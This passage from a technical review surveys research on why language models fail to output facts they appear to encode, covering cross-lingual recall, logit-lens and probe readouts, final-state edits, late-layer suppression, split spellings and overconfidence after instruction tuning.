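Training can also make answers more consistent, though the gains so far are modest. In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues tested several training methods on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the same questions in twelve languages. Before training, Qwen chose the right option for 54% of questions in the better-resourced languages, but was right in all twelve languages for only 5.3% of facts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers across languages raised that figure by 2.4 points. Accuracy rose more on questions without answer options, by 9.4 points in languages from the training set and 8.2 in others.

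### Do languages share the fact?

All of this assumes that a model's languages share a store of facts, or at least a stage of processing. Evidence from 2026 supports a shared processing stage but casts doubt on a shared store of facts.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the shared stage using pairs of prompts with the same content in two languages, one that Gemma-3-4B handled well and one that it handled badly. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy was 22% when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from an unrelated question left accuracy near chance.

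A state from one language can thus supply the answer in another. But each answer was a letter from A to D, so the copied state may have carried only the letter. In translation, which is a better test of shared meaning, the matching state also did better than an unrelated one from layer 17, but only slightly. The model settled on a specific non-English output language only around layer 24 of 34. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but neither task required the models to recall stored facts.

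Other researchers question whether the shared stage is in English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens showed much more English than either a trained version of the lens or a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. The researchers could not establish which method was right. A bias towards English could explain why the logit lens shows "Ottawa" instead of the city's Chinese name, but not why it shows Ottawa instead of Toronto, so there is still evidence that the right answer was present.

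The objection to a shared store is more serious. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then estimated how much each appearance improved accuracy on questions in language A:

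accuracy in A = *α* + *β*[A] · (appearances in A) + *β*[B] · (appearances in B)

The ratio *β*[B] / *β*[A] measures how much reading a fact in the other language helps, relative to reading it in the language of the question. It would be 100% if the languages shared all their facts. For English and Arabic, it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and only 5.9% in one with 7 billion.

This separation can arise without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English, identical except that each had its own set of tokens. The ratio was about zero, but it rose to 83% when they forced matching tokens in the two copies to share half of their embedding.

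These models were trained on far less text than commercial ones, and larger models may share more between languages. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) found partial sharing in other bilingual models. Disabling neurons identified in one language also harmed recall in a second language, but usually less than disabling neurons identified in the second language. The overlap with English was greater for German and French than for Arabic and Chinese.

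Web pages in many languages mention Ottawa, so a model could learn about it separately in English and Chinese. If the model stores facts separately by language and learned an obscure one only from English pages, it might never retrieve that fact when asked in Chinese. The model would have encoded the fact but would have no retrieved answer to put into Chinese.

### Names, and evidence from larger models

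A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned because it does not connect a foreign form of a name with the form it learned. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested twelve open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The better a model translated the names of subjects between two languages, the more consistently it recalled facts in both, with correlations above 0.7. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt substantially improved recall.

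The language of names affects accuracy in larger models too. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) used questions about subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one language. When they kept the names in that language and translated the rest of the question, Google's Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost when the whole question was translated.

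They also asked whether the wrong answers in other languages were unrelated to the right one or scattered around it. When asked in Hindi what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992, but it often got the year wrong in Hebrew. Over repeated samples, its wrong answers clustered around 1992. Piratla and colleagues concluded that the model had access to the fact and was merely less certain of it in the other language.

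To test this more widely, they averaged ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For about 90% of the questions, the average answers in the two languages were as close to each other as correct answers normally are. That figure includes questions that the models answered correctly in both languages, so it is not the share of errors that hid a right answer. A cluster of years around 1992 could also come from a good guess about when such an organisation would have started.

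Changing the language a model reasons in gives more direct evidence that it can recall the fact. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on the same kind of question, without access to outside sources. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points over answering directly, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. The gain was 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. This worked slightly better than telling the model which language the Wikipedia article was in.

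## When the right answer is decodable inside but another word is written

LLaMA2-7B's middle layers favoured "Ottawa" before the model wrote the Chinese name for Toronto. Translation into Chinese was an obvious step at which the model could have lost the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson looked for the same kind of loss in English questions with English answers, which need no translation.

### Reading and writing the first token

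Ruscio and Thompson follow only the first token of an answer. They call the token readable if a tool can pick it out from hidden states between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They count it as written if it has the highest final logit among content tokens, those containing a letter or a digit. In a readable failure, the tool finds the right token but the model writes a different one.

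The right token counts as readable only if it outscores the first tokens of decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind. If the question is about someone's occupation, the decoys are other occupations, so it isn't enough for a tool to detect that the answer is an occupation.

Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They got the full answer right 14–28% of the time, which left about 360 to 430 failures per model.

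Ruscio and Thompson used three tools, or readers, to look for the right token in these failures. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned reader, used a learned linear translation from each layer to the final one. The third was a probe trained to match hidden states with the embeddings of the right tokens. As a control, they trained the same probe again with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right.

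| Model | Logit lens | Tuned reader | Probe | Probe with random labels | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 41.5% | 27.2% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.3% | 39.3% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
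| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 37.8% | 30.3% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.0% |

The right answer was readable in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model and the reader. Different readers often worked on different failures, and all three worked on only 10–16%. The choice of tool also mattered when Cárdenas Piepereit looked for the names of objects in three small models. Comparing hidden states revealed information about the name for every model and type of description, but inserting the same states into a separate prompt and reading the next token did little better than chance.

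The probe trained on random labels still flagged 10–15% of failures as readable, although it never learned which answers were right. The properly trained probe flagged 14 to 21 percentage points more, and this difference is the study's best evidence that hidden states favour the right token. The other two readers had no equivalent control, so under either of them a token might score higher than its decoys just because it is common, whatever the question.

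The readable token affects the output. Ruscio and Thompson removed its direction from the hidden state at the layer where it was easiest to read, and the token's final logit fell by 1.4 to 3.5 relative to its rival's. Removing a random direction changed the difference by less than 0.1. Some of this effect is expected from the model's architecture. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so anything removed midway tends to be missing at the end.

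### The margin between the right token and its rival

Whether the model writes the right token depends on the selection margin. If *a* is the right token and *b* is its strongest rival, the margin is the difference between their logits:

margin = *h* · *W*[*a*] − *h* · *W*[*b*]

In the earlier toy example, "Louisiana" had a logit of 3 and "Texas" had 3.5, so the margin was −0.5. A negative margin can mean that the right token's logit is too low, that the rival's is too high, or both.

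To find out which matters more, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state. They moved it in the direction of the right token's row until that token had as much support as right tokens typically had when the model succeeded:

*h*′ = *h* + (*T* − *h* · *u*) *u*

Here *u* is the right token's row scaled to length one, and *T* is the median value of *h* · *u* among the model's successes. The edit put the right token first in 83–92% of failures. Moving the state equally far in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to its typical level in successes instead put the right token first in only 3–8% of failures. The main deficit in these final states is therefore too little support for the right token.

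The edit can also help the rival, because the two tokens' rows may point in similar directions. The excess measures how far the rival would still be ahead after the edit:

excess = *h*′ · *W*[*b*] − *h*′ · *W*[*a*]

In the toy example, *h* was (2, 1), and the rows were (1, 1) for "Louisiana" and (1.5, 0.5) for "Texas". If the edit raises the logit of "Louisiana" from 3 to 6, the state becomes (3.5, 2.5), which also raises the logit of "Texas" from 3.5 to 6.5. "Texas" still leads by 0.5, so the model prints it. If the row for "Texas" were (2, −0.5), its logit would still start at 3.5 but rise only to 5.75, and the model would print "Louisiana".

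Ruscio and Thompson could calculate the excess before making any edit. It was positive for 7–16% of failures, and the edit repaired none of these. The edit repaired all but at most four of the remaining failures in each model, and in those exceptions a third token scored highest or there was a tie. The excess therefore predicted almost perfectly whether the edit would work, but this follows from the arithmetic of the final step, so we learn little from it about how the network came to favour the rival.

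In a repeat of the experiment on five newer Qwen3 models, the edit worked less well in the smaller ones, where the excess was more often positive.

| Qwen3 model | Positive excess | Right first token after the edit | Fully correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.7% | 47.0% | 20.7% |
| 1.7B | 42.8% | 56.9% | 22.1% |
| 4B | 24.4% | 75.1% | 34.4% |
| 8B | 26.3% | 73.2% | 29.6% |
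| 14B | 14.3% | 85.4% | 37.1% |

These figures replace a conclusion that Ruscio and Thompson published in March 2026 and withdrew in October. They had concluded that some models lacked support for the right answer, while in others the competing answers were too strong. But their code had normalized the final state twice, which distorted the logits. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, the distorted logits matched the model's actual top token only 16% of the time. In the corrected experiment, which also used different prompts, the edit recovered the first token in 91% of that model's failures, a rate similar to those of the other models.

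### What the edit leaves unexplained

Unlike answer-blind methods, the edit needs the right answer as input, so it cannot correct a model whose user doesn't already know the answer. The high success rate also doesn't show that the model nearly had the answer, because a comparable edit towards a wrong token would raise that token's logit in the same way.

Most of the repaired answers went wrong after the first token. In the eight main models, only 30–38% of failures became fully correct answers. The edit affects a single step, so the model has to produce the rest of the answer unaided. Many names share a first token, so a model pushed to begin with "Leon" could finish with the wrong Leonardo, or with a Leonard. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since the first token narrows the possibilities.

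However, the edit did more than enforce the format. In the Qwen3 models, restricting the first token to content tokens alone corrected only 1.5–5% of failures.

### Is the answer on the tip of the tongue?

Ruscio and Thompson found that readable failures were no easier to repair than other failures. The edit recovered the first token in 74–90% of readable failures, depending on the model and the reader, compared with 83–92% of all failures. Readable failures should have been easier to repair if they were like a word on the tip of the tongue.

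Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The readable failure recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Some of these comparisons matched records by the text of the question, which could mix up repeated questions, so they treat them as provisional. The Qwen3 runs avoided this problem and showed the same pattern.

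One possible reason is that readable failures have stronger rivals. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, half of the readable failures had a positive excess, compared with 20% of the unreadable failures paired with them. Ruscio and Thompson do not consider this explanation established. A token that is easy to read in the middle of the network is not necessarily close to being written at the end.

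Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the analogy through models' behaviour in a separate paper, also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*. People in the tip-of-the-tongue state often find the word when someone gives them its first sound. Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, excluding questions with single-token answers.

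The cue corrected 22–49% of errors, and more than 40% in every model except the three least accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them, including 47% for Llama-3.1-70B. Random first tokens made every model less accurate, so the improvement did not come simply from supplying a first token.

The cue worked best when the model already ranked the right first token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand. A high final rank for the right token therefore seems to help, whereas having the answer readable in the middle layers did not help in Ruscio and Thompson's experiment. But the two experiments measure success differently, because the cue supplies the first token and tests whether the model can finish the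 answer, while the edit tests whether the right first token becomes the model's top choice.

A cue can also help a model that has never stored the fact. As Sok and colleagues point out, anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, they compared the right start with a wrong one that had about the same probability under the model and fit the same type of answer, such as "L" for London. They used questions for which the right start was not among the model's top candidates.

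The four models in this test (7 to 70 billion parameters) usually changed their answers after either cue, which suggests that they were not committed to their first answers. But they continued more confidently from the right start in 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. They thus showed some recognition of the right start, but it was too weak to be of much use without the cue. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 different first characters, it usually continued more confidently from its own wrong start than from the right one.

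Unlike people with a word on the tip of the tongue, the models recognized the start of the right answer only modestly better than chance and tended to prefer their own wrong answers. The analogy better fits the findings that many errors begin with the first token and that a small cue can correct them. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty was highest at the first token and fell sharply afterwards.

### The advantage of common tokens

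Some tokens have an advantage before the model takes the particular question into account. To measure it, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 prompts, giving an average state *h̄*, and split the margin in two:

margin = *h̄* · (*W*[*a*] − *W*[*b*]) + (*h* − *h̄*) · (*W*[*a*] − *W*[*b*])

The first term, the baseline, is the margin the average state would give. The second is what the particular question adds. The baseline favoured the rival in 67–82% of failures. Tokens common in ordinary text tended to have higher baseline logits, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57. The result was similar when Ruscio and Thompson averaged over Wikipedia passages.

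A rare name may therefore start at a disadvantage against a common one. But some of this pattern is expected, because the rival is defined as the strongest of thousands of wrong tokens, and a high baseline helps a token become the strongest.

Token frequency does not seem to be the main cause of these errors, because removing its influence repairs few of them. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with token frequency from the final state, the right token came first in only 2–5% of failures, compared with 0.5–2% after a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, the removal worked no better than the random change. It takes away some of the common token's advantage, but the right token's score is still usually too low for it to come first.

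### The same question in two formats

Some correct answers appear only when the prompt format changes. Ruscio and Thompson presented each of 500 questions in up to four formats without changing the wording of the question itself. For example, they used the labels "Question" and "Answer", used "Q" and "A", or added "The answer is" after the question. Each model answered 18 to 45 questions correctly in one format but not in another. The model had evidently encoded those facts, and the format determined whether it produced them. These were fewer than one in ten of the questions, so changing the format alone would correct only a small share of errors.

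They then copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run normally. This made the right token the top prediction in 56–89% of the failing cases. Copying a state from a successful answer to a different question worked in at most 12%, so the original copied state must have carried something specific to the fact.

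For most of these questions, the last quarter of the network could output the right token if it received a suitable state, and the difference between success and failure arose in earlier layers. This suggests failed recall more than late layers discarding an answer, though the experiment does not show where the model first retrieved the fact.

Further copying experiments looked separately at attention and at each layer's small neural network, called an MLP.

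| What the researchers copied | Right first token, same question | Right first token, different question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter | 56–89% | 0–12% |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The MLP outputs carried information about the particular fact in all eight models. The attention outputs did so clearly in only two, because in several others copying them from a different question worked almost as well. Copying outputs from a band of middle layers also recovered 39–74% of the failing cases, further evidence that support for the answer builds up before the final layers. All these percentages are imprecise because there were so few questions per model.

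### Do late layers override the right answer?

Researchers had earlier proposed that a model can reach the right answer partway through its layers and then lose it in the last ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) called this "overthinking" in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 open models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with worked examples that were all mislabeled.

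In the early layers, accuracy measured with the logit lens was about the same whether the examples were labelled correctly or wrongly. Beyond a certain layer, accuracy kept improving with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, skipping everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48% and made little difference with correct ones.

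Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism, in late layers that copied the wrong labels from the examples. On average, removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reported that such heads also contribute to solving a cipher and to addition in base 8, so removing them could damage other abilities.

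In these experiments, the prompt taught the model to give wrong answers. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied a case closer to ordinary hallucination by asking Llama2-7B-chat about the same fact in different ways. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But when they asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". They counted this as a hallucination, although it is closer to a refusal to answer.

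For each kind of fact, Jiang and colleagues found the layer at which the right token most often ranked first. On average, it ranked first there in 78% of successful runs but only 31% of failures. In some failures, later layers then suppressed the right token. They concluded that in most failures the model had never extracted the fact.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) divided errors in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J in a similar way, but used a looser test. It counted an error as a failure to extract the answer if the right token had ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer while the model processed the subject's name. For Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means the top 320. A rank near 320 is weak evidence that the model had found the answer.

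Late suppression occurs even when the model answers correctly. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the final layer lowered the probability of the right answer in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. Attention heads in that layer added support for frequent tokens such as "and" and "a", and the layer's MLP moved the hidden state towards an average token. When the researchers blocked both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital city rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

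They interpret this as protection against overconfidence. Training penalizes a model heavily for a confident wrong prediction, so it can do better on average by keeping some probability on common words. But lowering the right answer's probability does not by itself make a wrong city more probable than the right one. Removing the frequency direction gave Ruscio and Thompson small gains, which suggests that this kind of caution rarely determines which of two candidate answers the model writes.

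DoLa tries to make models more accurate by favouring next tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. It assumes that facts emerge gradually and become stronger in the later layers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, but left Llama 3 8B at 32% and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

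In the models studied, the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise sharply at the same layer, so the early layers gave little indication of which answer was right. This weakens the general claim that the truth appears first and a falsehood later replaces it.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim of late suppression in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, using a task that requires no factual recall. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always one, two or three, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet at the word's last token, probes could recover the right count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words not used to train the probes.

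Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues found that the last two layers widened the gap between the wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answered "1", the final attention step widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and the last two MLPs by another 12. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all the widening came from the final MLP. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

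This measure of suppression also rises when a layer promotes the wrong answer without reducing support for the right one. The late layers may have made the error worse, but some of the information about the count was lost before it reached them. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict the number, than at the end of the word.

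## When probability is on the right answer but the output is wrong

The selection margin compares one right token with one rival, but many answers can begin in several ways. If the right answer's probability is divided among several first tokens, the model can output a wrong answer that has only one first token, even if that answer is less probable in total. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where "PC" can take probability away from "computer".

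Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for something similar in factual errors. They concluded that larger models often answer wrongly "despite knowing the answer".

### Adding up the spellings

Yeom and colleagues define a concept as the set of all names and spellings that count as the same answer. They took the accepted answers that came with each question, usually 5 to 20, and varied the capitalization and the space in front. They then collected the first token of every version, which typically gave 12 to 20 tokens. The total probability of these tokens is P_mass:

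P_mass = sum of p(*v*) over all tokens *v* that begin an accepted version of the answer

In the paper's main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131. These add up to 0.490, but the paper gives the total as 0.501, so other spellings presumably supply the rest. "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. The software prints the most probable single token, so the answer begins with "Mos", even though the accepted beginnings together have about half the probability.

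However, "Saint" and "St" also begin the names of many other cathedrals, and "C" could begin a wide range of answers. P_mass counts all the probability on these three as support for Saint Basil's.

### How often it happens

The main experiment tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, which had extra training in following requests. Each model answered 3,000 short questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Yeom and colleagues called a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2 at the first token. Percentages in the last three columns are shares of each model's wrong answers.

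| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | Commitment failures | With a wrong first token | With an acceptable first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16.5% | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.0% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.6% | 26.0% | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 31.5% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 40.7% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 15.7% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
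| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% | 28.1% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 32.6% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47.0% | 10.2% | 36.8% |

The rate rises with model size in both families, including at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the number of commitment failures also rises, from 401 to 780, while the number of other errors falls from 2,158 to 879.

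Split spellings explain very few of these errors in the largest models. They can cause an error only when the first token is wrong, which limits them to 3–10% of wrong answers. Even among those, the Saint Basil's error is unusual. In the median case, the wrong token alone had 1.13 times the combined probability of all the accepted beginnings in the smallest model of each family, 1.45 times in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.65 times in Qwen2.5-72B.

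Yeom and colleagues also tried grouping the spellings and choosing the most probable group. This corrected 2.4% of the errors with a wrong first token in Llama-3.1-70B (about four questions) and 1.8% in Qwen2.5-72B (about two questions).

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of multiple-choice questions, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They worked out when split spellings could change an answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other wordings, which is too little to close the 0.20 gap. When instruction-tuned models saw the answer options and two worked examples, split spellings could have affected at most 5% of their predictions.

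Yeom and colleagues emphasize how the right answer's probability is spread across different spellings. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable accepted token averaged 0.26 when the model chose a wrong first token, and 0.78 when it answered correctly and passed the threshold. But total P_mass differed by about as much, at roughly 0.26 and 0.79. They acknowledge in their appendix that the failures mostly reflect a lower total probability on the right answer, and that its spread across spellings played a smaller part.

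### Does the model know the answer?

A P_mass of 0.2 is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model narrows each of 100 questions down to two candidates and gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If those probabilities are accurate and the model always outputs the more likely candidate, it gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. In all 40 errors, the right answer had a probability of 40%, so every error counts as a commitment failure, even though the model only made a good guess between two candidates. A larger model that narrows the candidates down better could have more errors of this kind, which is the pattern in the table.

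P_mass behaves somewhat like the probability of a good guess. In Qwen3.5-9B, when P_mass was between 0.2 and 0.4, about a quarter of the answers were right. Across the seven smaller instruction-tuned models, P_mass differed from accuracy by an average of 2 to 10 percentage points.

In about 80% of commitment failures, the answer begins with an acceptable token and then goes wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, although most of it may have been for Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass cannot separate the two. Even when accepted first tokens had at least 80% of the probability, 31% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers counted as wrong.

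Common opening words add to the problem, because if an accepted answer begins with "The", any probability on that word counts as support for the answer. Yeom and colleagues left out line breaks and versions in all capitals because these would match too many answers, but they do not mention leaving out "The".

Yeom and colleagues also checked whether the second token still matched an accepted answer. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, it did in 77% and 83% of the errors that began with an acceptable token. The model then gave its second token nearly all of the probability, which they interpret as early commitment to a whole phrase. Their examples include "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington" and "New York Times" in place of "New York".

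These examples conflict with the scoring rule, which counts an answer as right if it contains an accepted answer. "George Washington Carver" contains "George Washington", so it should have counted as correct. It is therefore unclear what the errors in this group look like, and some may be right answers in a form the dataset does not list.

The results for full-sentence answers do not settle the question either. According to the main text, Qwen3.5-9B assigned the right answer an average P_mass of 0.77 at the point where it named a wrong one, but according to an appendix, it assigned the right answer almost no probability in such cases.

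### Right answers marked as wrong

String matching often rejects correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people check answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. The measured accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 33.9% under exact matching to 75.8% under human checking. Exact matching rejected some answers because they used a different form of a name from the reference answer, as with "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

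Yeom and colleagues used a looser rule than exact matching, so their labels should contain fewer such mistakes. The problem also depends on the questions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), string matching put GPT-4's accuracy on Natural Questions at 61.8%, while human judges put it at 80.3%. On TriviaQA, the figures were much closer, at 82.1% and 86.8%.

Such mistakes could inflate the rate of commitment failures. A right answer in an unlisted form will often begin with an accepted token and have a high P_mass, so it would count as an error "despite knowing". As models improve, these rejected answers could make up a growing share of the apparent errors, which would make the rate rise with model size. How much of the trend comes from this is unknown. One way to find out is to have another model compare the answers by meaning, as *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) did for both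 collections.

### What instruction tuning changes

Yeom and colleagues also tested the nine corresponding base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The largest base models had rates of commitment failure similar to those of their tuned versions (42% and 41% for Qwen2.5-72B, and 40% and 47% for Llama-3.1-70B). Three of the small Qwen base models had rates of 0.4–2%, but they usually began their output with a line break, so P_mass at the first token is weak evidence of what they would have answered.

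Tuned and base models differ more clearly in how much probability they gave a wrong first token when they chose one. In tuned models, the average rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models, it stayed at roughly 0.3. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models more confident in their wrong answers without greatly changing how often the right answer has some support.

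The effect of tuning on this rate depends on the threshold. At 0.1, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B was 56% before tuning and 54% after, but at 0.4, it rose from 20% to 37%. Tuning evidently leaves fewer cases of modest support for the right answer and more of strong support, at least for the first token.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied confidence in whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size, while tuned models were often overconfident.

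Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training objectives. Pretraining penalizes inaccurate probabilities, so a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could improve its score by lowering its confidence. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't create the same pressure.

Three versions of Mistral-7B support this account. The version tuned only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one that was then trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones became much less so. "Instruction tuning" may therefore be too broad a name for the cause of the lost calibration, at least in this model.

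### Errors about facts the model usually gets right

A more direct test of knowledge is whether the model can answer the question correctly at other times. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, did this with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the accepted one and as unknown if none did, and set aside the few questions in between.

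They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. One version asked for accurate answers. Another imitated users with various personalities, and a third described a weak student, Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The prompt in the harshest version included three wrong answers to other questions.

The models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, or 4–14% excluding the version that contained wrong answers. Llama had answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

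In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more natural prompts, including requests for help like those real users make. The models still got 4–11% of the known questions wrong. The researchers checked 40 of the apparent errors by hand and found only one right answer among them, so string matching seems to have marked few right answers as wrong.

These figures give a rough idea of how many errors occur despite knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right in all six attempts and 30.6% wrong in all six. With natural prompts, it got 5.2% of the known questions wrong, which is 3.4% of all the questions. Known facts would therefore account for about a tenth of its errors. The same calculation gives 4–10% across the three models and two collections. The true share would be higher if the models store some "unknown" facts but need a different prompt,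 or reasoning, to produce them.

Errors on known facts are also easier to correct by prompting. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text", the models corrected 9–51% of these errors, but only 1–3% of their errors on unknown facts. Some of this difference follows from how the questions were labelled. The models had already answered every known question correctly six times, so almost any change of prompt could restore the right answer.

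*HACK* also steered the models with an added vector, as Lu and colleagues did for translation. The vector was the average difference between the models' states in correct and incorrect answers, so it didn't contain the answer to any particular question. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on unknown facts. This supports the distinction, although most errors on known facts remained.

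The prompt strongly affects which known facts a model gets wrong. For any two versions of the prompt, only 29–47% of the questions a model missed under at least one version were missed under both. Different models also missed mostly different questions, even among those that both had answered correctly six times. So many of these errors seem to come from how a particular model responds to a particular prompt, rather than from facts that are especially hard to put into words.

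Hidden states carry some information about the kind of error. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between correct answers, errors on known facts, and errors on unknown facts. It was right about half the time with the milder prompts and 60–70% of the time with the harshest one, compared with 33% by chance.

### Confident errors on known facts

If a model had the right answer but failed to retrieve it on one occasion, we might expect it to be uncertain. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), using base and tuned versions of the same three model families. They measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

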